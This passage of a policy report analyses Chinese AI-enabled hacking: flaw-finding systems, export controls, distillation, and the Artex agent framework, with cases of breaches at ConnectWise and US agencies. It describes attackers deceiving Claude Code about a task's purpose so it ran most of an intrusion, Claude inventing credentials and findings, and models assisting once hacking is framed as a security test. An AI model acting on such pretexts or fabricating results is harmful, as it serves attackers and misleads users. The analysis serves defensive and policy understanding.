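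In a November report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reach the more alarming conclusion that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. That is fair, since several estimates are now below six months, but AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July. Both countries' models are improving quickly, and that improvement is a greater threat to a hospital with old software than the exact size of the gap.

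### Tulongfeng

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build exploits for them on its own. The company did not release it to the public, but gave more than 40 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Those organisations have since found more than 10,000 flaws.

China's best-known answer to Anthropic's Mythos is Tulongfeng, a flaw-finding system from Qihoo 360, the security company that also invested in the hacking contractor i-Soon. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented it at a conference in Beijing on 24 June and called it "China's version of Mythos". A companion system, Yitianzhen, automates defence. 360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*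 (2026).

About 3 percent of the claimed flaws have therefore been confirmed. This figure doesn't show how accurate Tulongfeng is, because 360 did not say how many of the flaws the authorities had examined. If they had examined all 3,432, the system would be very inaccurate. If they had examined only 150, they would have confirmed 70 percent of those. Confirmation is slow elsewhere too, including for the findings of Mandiant's AI system.

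The 105 confirmed flaws are good evidence that Tulongfeng finds real flaws and that the Chinese state knows about some of them. The count does not show how serious the flaws are, or whether a human team could have found them as quickly. It also does not show whether Tulongfeng can write exploits, an ability that was a large part of what made Mythos Preview frightening.

Zhou also conceded that Chinese models had "a 20 per cent-30 per cent gap in base capability". He did not name a test, and the gap varies widely between tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a rough check, because Zhipu released GLM-5.2, then the best open Chinese model, eight days before Zhou spoke. On a common test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Mythos Preview 89.6, a gap of 16 percent. GLM-5.2 was 44 percent below the best American score on a set of hard hacking puzzles and 63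 percent below on ExploitBench. Zhou's figure is therefore reasonable for general ability but understates the gap in building exploits.

360 says it makes up for the weaker model by combining it with security expertise, flaw databases and automated tools. Zhou compared the American approach to raising a genius hacker and his own to organising a professional team. His approach is plausible, especially for finding flaws, where a long search by a mediocre model can still find many. His claims that the result equals Mythos and that only 360 has made the approach work are advertising. Improvements in the underlying models may also have outdated his comparison. By August GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

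### Who gets the tools first

Zhou called flaw-finding AI a national strategic asset that could protect important infrastructure and give an advantage in attack. In his reported remarks, he did not say who would get to use Tulongfeng first. 360 already sells security to government bodies, so those bodies are likely to be among the first users.

Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a select group of launch partners got access first, and that the announcement of this arrangement echoed Anthropic's language about Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

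Zhipu also tested the model on real software with universities and security companies. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). Some flaws were about 40 years old. ChinaTechNews reports that the flaws were verified and that some were in Windows, macOS and Android. The total is smaller than Tulongfeng's, but probably more impressive if the verification was careful.

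Two of the companies that helped with these tests, Qi An Xin and Venustech, have large state-owned shareholders, so firms with close ties to the state worked with one of China's best flaw-finding models before the public could download it. Such early access is normal for security testing, and American companies had it with Mythos. But China's official policy also encourages researchers to report the flaws they find to state databases, including the MSS's.

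### Why China wants its own Mythos

Chinese officials and executives say they are responding to an American threat. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and complained that American organisations could use it to scan Chinese software while China had no access to it, a risk he called "one-way transparency". He argued that a Chinese equivalent would deter the United States, as nuclear-armed states deter one another.

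The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows roughly what the other could do in return. A stock of secret software flaws deters nobody until its owner reveals it, and then the other side can start repairing the flaws. The stock also shrinks when someone else finds and fixes a flaw. An argument about national survival also helps Zhou sell a product.

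His complaint about access is much stronger. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to keep foreign nationals from using a version of Mythos, so Chinese companies could not have scanned their own software with it even if Anthropic had been willing. Any government in that position would want a substitute. Even a purely defensive substitute would need to find flaws in Windows and Android, because Chinese hospitals and factories use them.

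Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a calmer version of this argument in September 2026, in the journal of China's internet regulator. He cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, which made complex attacks much cheaper and put Chinese infrastructure at serious risk.

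Cyberattacks were only one of six AI risks Chen listed, and he put political security first. He worried that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. Martin notes that Chen left out China's own use of AI in hacking. The article is good evidence of how the ministry wants other Chinese officials to see the problem, but it contains little information about what the ministry itself is building.

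Mythos probably sped up a Chinese effort that was already under way. The PLA and the MSS were supporting contests between automated hacking systems in the late 2010s. Tulongfeng appeared less than three months after Mythos Preview, and Zhou used Mythos to explain why China could not wait for its own models to catch up.

### Chips and computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 but has changed the limits several times. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case in January 2026, while Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits.

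American officials think some Chinese companies use banned chips anyway. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using them for Kimi K3, one of the world's best open models. Either Moonshot got around the controls or it built the model without the banned chips. In both cases, the controls may not be enough to keep Chinese models far behind.

The chip controls may still be holding China back. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, says they have prevented Chinese models from catching up with American ones, although the gap has narrowed. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so the controls are not the only reason for the gap.

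Chinese chips are the obvious way around the export controls, and the state promotes them heavily through its chip funds and procurement rules. They have been better for running models than for training them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia for training, while still using Huawei's chips to run the model. That evidence is now old, and in January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware.

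AISI's tests show how cheaply a security service could run a finished model. In July, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with the American models. In the December tests, each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

These prices are tiny by the standards of the contractor market. A provincial bureau with 5 million yuan ($700,000), the rough annual budget estimated above for one of i-Soon's customers, could pay for about 15,000 attempts with GLM-5.2, or about 60 every working day. Most would fail, since GLM-5.2 on average got only about a third of the way through AISI's simulated network. The bureau would also need competent staff to choose targets, check results and clean up after agents that went wrong, and a shortage of such staff would probably limit it long before a shortage of chips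 did.

Export controls therefore do little to stop Chinese hackers from using existing models. They matter more for the next generation, because training a better model takes far more computing power than running one. They could also limit a service that wanted to run many thousands of agents at once or search all the world's important software for flaws.

### Copying American models

Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Distillation is normal when a company uses its own models or has permission. American companies generally forbid competitors to distill their models, and do not offer them in China.

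In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of distilling American models on a huge scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says they have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions by buying access from grey-market resellers. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

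The agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' development, not a supplement to it. Anthropic's figures cast doubt on whether this is true of every company. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000, or 1 percent, to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other American companies, and a small amount of well-chosen data can be valuable, but 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be little data on which to base a leading model.

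In what Martin reports of his article, Chen argues for spreading AI more widely but does not directly answer these accusations or dispute that the copying took place. He criticises American technology controls, alleged monopolies and "closed-source ecosystems", and calls AI an "international public good" that poorer countries should share.

It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models to hack. The agencies say that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied abilities including software engineering, mathematics and legal work, but do not list hacking among them. Skill in software engineering helps a model find flaws. However, Kimi K3 failed to produce any exploits of the most serious kind in July, even though Moonshot had allegedly used data from Claude. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. A company can copy only what the other model produces, and the public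 versions of American models have safeguards that block much hacking work.

If that is right, Moonshot must have found another way to teach K3.1 Pro to build exploits. Constantin reports that the company gave K3 much more training, which could have included practice on real flaws. Distillation may therefore have given Chinese developers a cheap start, but they then had to develop the most dangerous skills themselves, which they seem to have done within months.

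### What state direction adds

The American agencies write that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government ordered it. Private companies have good reason to copy a better competitor without being told to, so the government only had to allow it.

Private companies also built nearly all the models in the table, and investors are eager to fund them. CAISI reports that Zhipu was valued at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by mid-July, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. The House Homeland Security Committee stresses that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help China's leading developers survive heavy losses. That support is real, but after such a rise in value Zhipu can raise money elsewhere.

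State policy has had a clearer influence on what happens to the models afterwards. The committee says China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also cites researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports that would leave foreign users dependent on Chinese technology. Companies have their own reasons to publish their models, such as winning customers who would never send their data to a server in China, but official approval makes it easier to keep publishing them.

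Open release is an odd policy for a state that wants an advantage in hacking, because it gives every criminal and foreign intelligence service the same model on the same day. It also helps defenders. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, used open-weight models to help fight off an AI model that broke into its systems in July 2026. Chinese hackers who run a model on their own computers gain privacy, because no American company can watch what they do or close their accounts, but so does everyone else who downloads the model.

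The state would benefit more from what companies do not publish. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model openly. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 81 percent for the public one. The removal did little to limit misuse worldwide, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, according to Moonshot. But Moonshot has, or knows how to make, a better hacking model than the one it released. China's intelligence law would make it hard for the company to refuse a ministry that asked for it, though there is no public evidence that any ministry has.

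Zhipu would be another natural company to ask. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed the allegation. An annex of the House committee's report covers the company and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. Despite the blacklisting, Zhipu has built one of the best open models for hacking.

Cyber ranges may also contribute training data. Martin reports that leaked documents appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to support those attacks. Using data from cyber ranges to train AI was an academic suggestion in 2022. If the documents are genuine, the idea has moved beyond that stage, although nobody has shown that it produced a better model.

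Beijing could also restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, which it has reportedly considered, according to the House committee. The security services would then have models their opponents lacked, at least until the next American model came out. But Chinese companies would lose many of the foreign users that the government has been urging them to win.

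## AI in Chinese cyber operations observed so far

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts belonging to two Chinese state-linked hacking groups, which had used chatbots mostly to translate, look things up and fix code. By late 2026 hackers linked to China were using AI agents to carry out large parts of an intrusion. Only a few such cases are public, and most of the public information about them comes from companies that sell AI or security products. The attributions range from "high confidence" that a Chinese state group was responsible to a remark that the methods look Chinese.

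### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its coding tool, against about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September and closed the accounts. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but published little evidence for this.

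People picked the targets, built the software that gave Claude its tasks, and deceived the model about what the work was for. Claude then examined the networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as which data to take.

That percentage measures the quantity of work, not its importance. A person may take only minutes to choose a target and an agent may then spend hours scanning it, but the scanning is worthless if the target was a bad choice.

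Most of the attacks failed. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that as many as four, or about 13 percent, had succeeded. Claude also invented some results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic called these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

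Other security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had released no technical traces that would let defenders look for the same hackers. Others pointed out that the campaign relied on well-known hacking tools and doubted that AI had added much. Anthropic also first announced that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

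These criticisms weaken the attribution more than the basic account of what happened. Anthropic could read the hackers' exchanges with Claude, so it was better placed to describe what the model did than to identify the hackers.

If the attribution is right, a Chinese state group chose an American model even though Anthropic does not offer it in China and could cut off access at any time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the party-state equips its hackers with AI, at least in 2025, when Chinese models were further behind American ones.

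### Thirteen servers in Hong Kong

By mid-2026 some hackers were using Chinese and American models side by side. In June the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack programs and the hackers' own logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The hackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro to find ways around defences, rework exploits and write fake web pages to deceive victims. They seem to have run the operation themselves and used the models for particular tasks.

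The hackers stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan government system for citizens' complaints. In Taiwan they attacked a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms company, among others. They also went after financial companies in Europe, Australia and Asia, and had begun to survey targets in the United States.

The attribution is much weaker than Anthropic's. SC Media describes the hackers' skills as consistent with those of groups based in China but does not name a state agency. A server in Hong Kong is weak evidence because anyone can rent one. The Taiwanese targets would interest Chinese intelligence, but stealing passwords through a payment platform looks more like ordinary crime. A contractor that hacks first and looks for a buyer later might do both, but nobody has publicly identified one.

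### Artex

Artex is a program that turns an AI model into a team of hacking agents. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents try to achieve it, handling steps from surveying a network to stealing data. Artex has no model of its own, so it must connect to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

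A Chinese security engineer published the code in July 2026. The Wall Street Journal identified him as Li Puhua (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). Li said he had meant it for research and for companies testing their own systems. Criminals and spies were using it by August. On 8 October, Li withdrew the code and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

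Copies and modified versions of Artex were already circulating when Li withdrew it, and at least one Chinese company sells access to a version. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers. An earlier search by the security company Censys had found about 1,600.

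The FBI found that the attacker-controlled panels it examined mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were cheap and good enough, and would apparently assist if the user described the work as a security test.

Because Artex is public, its use in an attack gives almost no indication of who was responsible. Thieves used it to take the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups that have used it, including two from North Korea and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group behind the intrusions into American telephone companies. Microsoft says these groups use Artex to speed up work they were already doing.

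CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a group it links to China attacked several high-value targets using Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Greig reports that Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using Artex to steal credentials for AI models. The groups used the stolen access to run the agents that looked for more credentials, so they did not need a state subsidy to pay for that AI use.

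### The ConnectWise intrusions

The best-described Chinese use of Artex concerns ConnectWise, an American company whose software helps other businesses manage their computers. In October 2026 Microsoft blamed the ConnectWise supply-chain attack on a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group had been using Artex since at least September against hundreds of organisations in fields such as defence, energy, finance and law.

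Storm-0940 first tried to guess its way into 327 accounts at eight organisations, making more than 151,000 unsuccessful attempts over four days. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that in nearly 98 percent of the activity, the system returned a message that the account was already locked. By that figure, only about 3,000 of the attempts had any chance of working, and a competent person would have stopped much sooner.

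The next day the group targeted ConnectWise's backup service with far more success, using stolen access to reach the Microsoft accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In some of them, the AI agents then changed accounts and privileges so that the hackers could return later. ConnectWise shut down several services for days.

It is unclear how many of the 2,250 organisations had data stolen. The FBI says the attack "enabled access" to them, but Microsoft wrote only that Storm-0940 had reached them, without saying how many were compromised. Kapko reports that Microsoft warned that a successful sign-in does not prove that data was stolen. Microsoft also said that most of the group's targeting failed, although in several cases the group gained high-level access within three hours.

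Microsoft tied the campaign to Storm-0940 because internet addresses that ConnectWise had published matched ones from Microsoft's own investigations. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026), ConnectWise's chief executive agreed that a Chinese state-aligned group appeared to be responsible, but relied partly on Microsoft's analysis. Matching addresses are useful but inconclusive evidence, because hackers rent servers whose addresses other customers may later use. Microsoft may have stronger evidence that it has not published.

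### The CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department

In late November 2026 the New York Times reported that the CIA and other American spy agencies had found a breach in a system they use. On 4 December it reported that officials now thought hackers tied to China were probably responsible for that breach and for others at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The hackers apparently used Artex, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026).

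Officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the system used by the CIA, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They were less sure about the breaches of the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that American police use to look up wanted people and stolen property, but some officials and outside experts called Chinese responsibility likely.

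The damage shown so far is less serious than the victims' names make it sound. The CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse public information. Pavithran reports in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that an American official told the Associated Press that the hackers had reached no classified information and that the agencies had dealt with the problem. The Jerusalem Post nevertheless calls the CIA and FBI systems "classified" in the headline of *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The crime database could be the more serious loss because it holds information about people and investigations, but investigators have not said what the hackers took.

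Nearly all of this comes from officials who spoke to one newspaper, and Reuters could not verify the story. The FBI's November alert about Artex did not mention these breaches or blame China. A newer FBI notice from 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), confirms that hackers have used tools like Artex to attack government and law enforcement since at least October, but ThreatRoundup notes that it names no victims. "Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for the AI in such tools.

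Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not establish who attacked the American agencies either. Storm-0940 may have done it, but nobody has publicly shown that it did. Artex was used in both cases, but so many groups now use it that this is weak evidence that the same group was responsible.

### Beijing's denials

China rejects the charge. Pavithran reports that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said Beijing opposed "politically motivated disinformation" and the use of cybersecurity to smear China. In October a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, had denied knowing anything about earlier Artex attacks.

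Beijing denies strong and weak accusations in much the same words, so its denials do little to help distinguish them. It also makes its own accusations. In October 2025 the MSS said the American NSA had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time. President Trump played down the latest breaches, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and adding that he thought America did it better.

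Mao's denial could well be true for some of the attacks. The South Korean thefts were for money, and a government may not know what criminals do with free software. It would be more surprising if Beijing knew nothing about intrusions into American intelligence agencies' systems by hackers who work for China's intelligence agencies.

### What security companies can count

Individual cases do not show how much Chinese hacking there is, so reports often cite security companies' totals, which measure different things. For 2024, CrowdStrike reported a 150 percent rise in China-linked intrusions, while Google reported a fall in zero-days exploited by Chinese groups. Both may be right, because a group can break into hundreds of networks with one old flaw.

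CrowdStrike reported a smaller rise of 38 percent in China-linked activity for 2025. It also reported 89 percent more attacks by hackers who use AI, but that figure includes criminals and hackers from every country, so it does not measure Chinese AI hacking. In June 2026 the company called China-linked hackers the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, but a group can rank first even if its activity falls.

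Microsoft's best-known AI figure counts cases of fake content, not intrusions. In July 2025 the company found more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make such content, over twice as many as in July 2024. The adversaries included Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China.

A security company mostly sees what happens to its customers. If it finds 20 Chinese intrusions among 1,000 customers one year and 30 among 1,500 similar customers the next, its count has risen by 50 percent, but each customer is no more likely to suffer an intrusion. Large Western companies also buy more security services than organizations such as the Afghan government do. Hunt.io learned about the Afghan breach because it found the attackers' servers.

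The figures are still useful as a minimum count of intrusions, provided the attributions are right. Adding together totals from different companies may count the same hackers twice, because each company has its own names for hacking groups.

The public cases probably also overrepresent uses of AI that are easy to detect. Microsoft can easily notice an agent that makes thousands of sign-in attempts, but a language model that summarises stolen emails on a computer in Chengdu leaves no trace on the victim's network. The public cases probably miss many uses that are harder to detect, some of which may be more useful to an intelligence service.

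### Does AI favour the country with more hackers?

China's hacking workforce may number in the tens of thousands. Whether AI makes so many people more useful or less depends on what limits the number of operations. A simple model is enough to show this:

operations = operators × operations per operator

The table applies it to two imaginary countries, one with 1,000 operators and the other with 100. All the numbers are made up.

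| What AI does | Operations per operator | Large force | Small force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 a year | 2,000 | 200 |
| Helps each operator | 10 a year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Does nearly everything, with enough computing power for 5,000 operations | Up to 100 a year | 5,000 | 5,000 |

China's opponents should worry most about the case in which AI helps each operator, because it multiplies the value of a large workforce. The large force still runs ten times as many operations as the small one, but its lead grows from 1,800 operations to 9,000.

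When AI does nearly everything, 50 people could supervise all 5,000 operations. The other 950 people in the large force would have nothing to add, so its advantage would disappear. The country with more computing power, currently the United States, would then do better. The number of targets worth attacking, or of analysts able to read what the agents steal, could also limit operations.

Hackers in the public cases seem to fall between these two situations. People still choose the targets and supervise the agents, which favours a country with many trained people. But the FBI also finds that Artex lets small groups with little expertise run several complicated operations at once, which helps North Korean groups and criminals at least as much as it helps the MSS. AI has probably increased the number of operations China can run while reducing its advantage over groups with far fewer people.

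### Speed at the expense of stealth

The model treats all operations as equally valuable, but some are worth more than others. Artex is fast but easy to detect. According to Microsoft research described by Greig (2026) in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, it does not try to hide by default and introduces no new attack techniques. It typically tries exploits for known flaws on a target until one works. Lin, of Twenty Technologies, told Nextgov/FCW that "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth".

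Using AI agents can get an operator into more networks but reduce their total time inside them. In another hypothetical example, an operator working by hand attempts two careful intrusions a year, and one succeeds and stays hidden for twelve months. With AI agents, the same operator attempts twenty and four succeed, but defenders find each one after a month. The operator gets four months of access in total instead of twelve.

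That trade-off suits an attacker who wants to copy a database and leave, but not a service that wants to read a foreign ministry's email for years. Nor does it suit Volt Typhoon, whose intrusions would be useful for sabotage only if they stayed undiscovered until a war. Because the MSS usually seeks long-term, covert access, Artex in its ordinary form seems badly suited to much of the ministry's work.

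Faster attacks give defenders less time to respond, and an intruder may need only a few hours to finish. The FBI now advises organisations to cut off stolen accounts automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards. Hackers can also adapt by using agents to find a way in before a skilled person takes over, or by making the software harder to detect. Salt Typhoon's use of Artex suggests that an experienced spying group finds it useful despite its faults.

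### Which state levers were involved

The table lists these cases alongside five of the party-state's levers. It also includes a case from an advisory that ten agencies from seven countries issued in October 2026, because that case has a named contractor. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) says that Integrity Tech, which operates many practice ranges, enabled hackers linked to the Chinese government. The hackers combined automated scanning with manual work, and the advisory does not attribute the campaign to AI agents.

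| Case | State funding | State training | Flaw reports | Contractor | Chinese AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 case | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | None reported, used Claude |
| Hunt.io's 2026 case | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Yes, DeepSeek, with Claude |
| VAPOR PANDA | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Yes, DeepSeek, with another model |
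| Storm-0940 and ConnectWise | Not known | Not known | No sign | Not known | Not known |
| CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Integrity Tech | Not known | Possible | No sign | Yes | None reported |

Most of the entries are "not known" because investigators publish what helps defenders, such as the addresses and tools that hackers used. The public rarely learns who trained or paid the hackers without a leak or an indictment. i-Soon had been in business for more than 13 years before its files appeared online, so later evidence may show that a contractor was involved in some of these cases.

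Flaw reporting is the lever with the most evidence against its importance in the operations observed so far. Storm-0940 entered through stolen access, and Artex generally relies on flaws that are already public. The eight flaws listed in the Integrity Tech advisory have official identifiers dating from 2014 to 2023. Hackers who succeed with flaws that old do not need secret reports from MIIT. The reports might matter more in careful operations against well-defended targets, but those are also the least likely to become public.

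Of the levers China has over its technology sector and talent, only Chinese models have clearly played a part in an observed AI-enabled cyber operation, and their role seems to have grown since 2025. Hackers who use an open-weight model can't be cut off by an account ban, as they can with Claude, but North Korean spies and ordinary thieves can use such a model too.

Artex is not a clear example of any lever. There is no public evidence that the state asked Li to write or publish it. China's rules on software flaws restrict the release of attack tools, so officials might have had grounds to stop him, though it is unclear whether the rules cover a general testing program. The code stayed online for about ten weeks. Dakota Cary told the New York Times that China's security services are often among the first to use a better hacking tool. In this case, they seem to have adopted a tool that was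 free to everyone.
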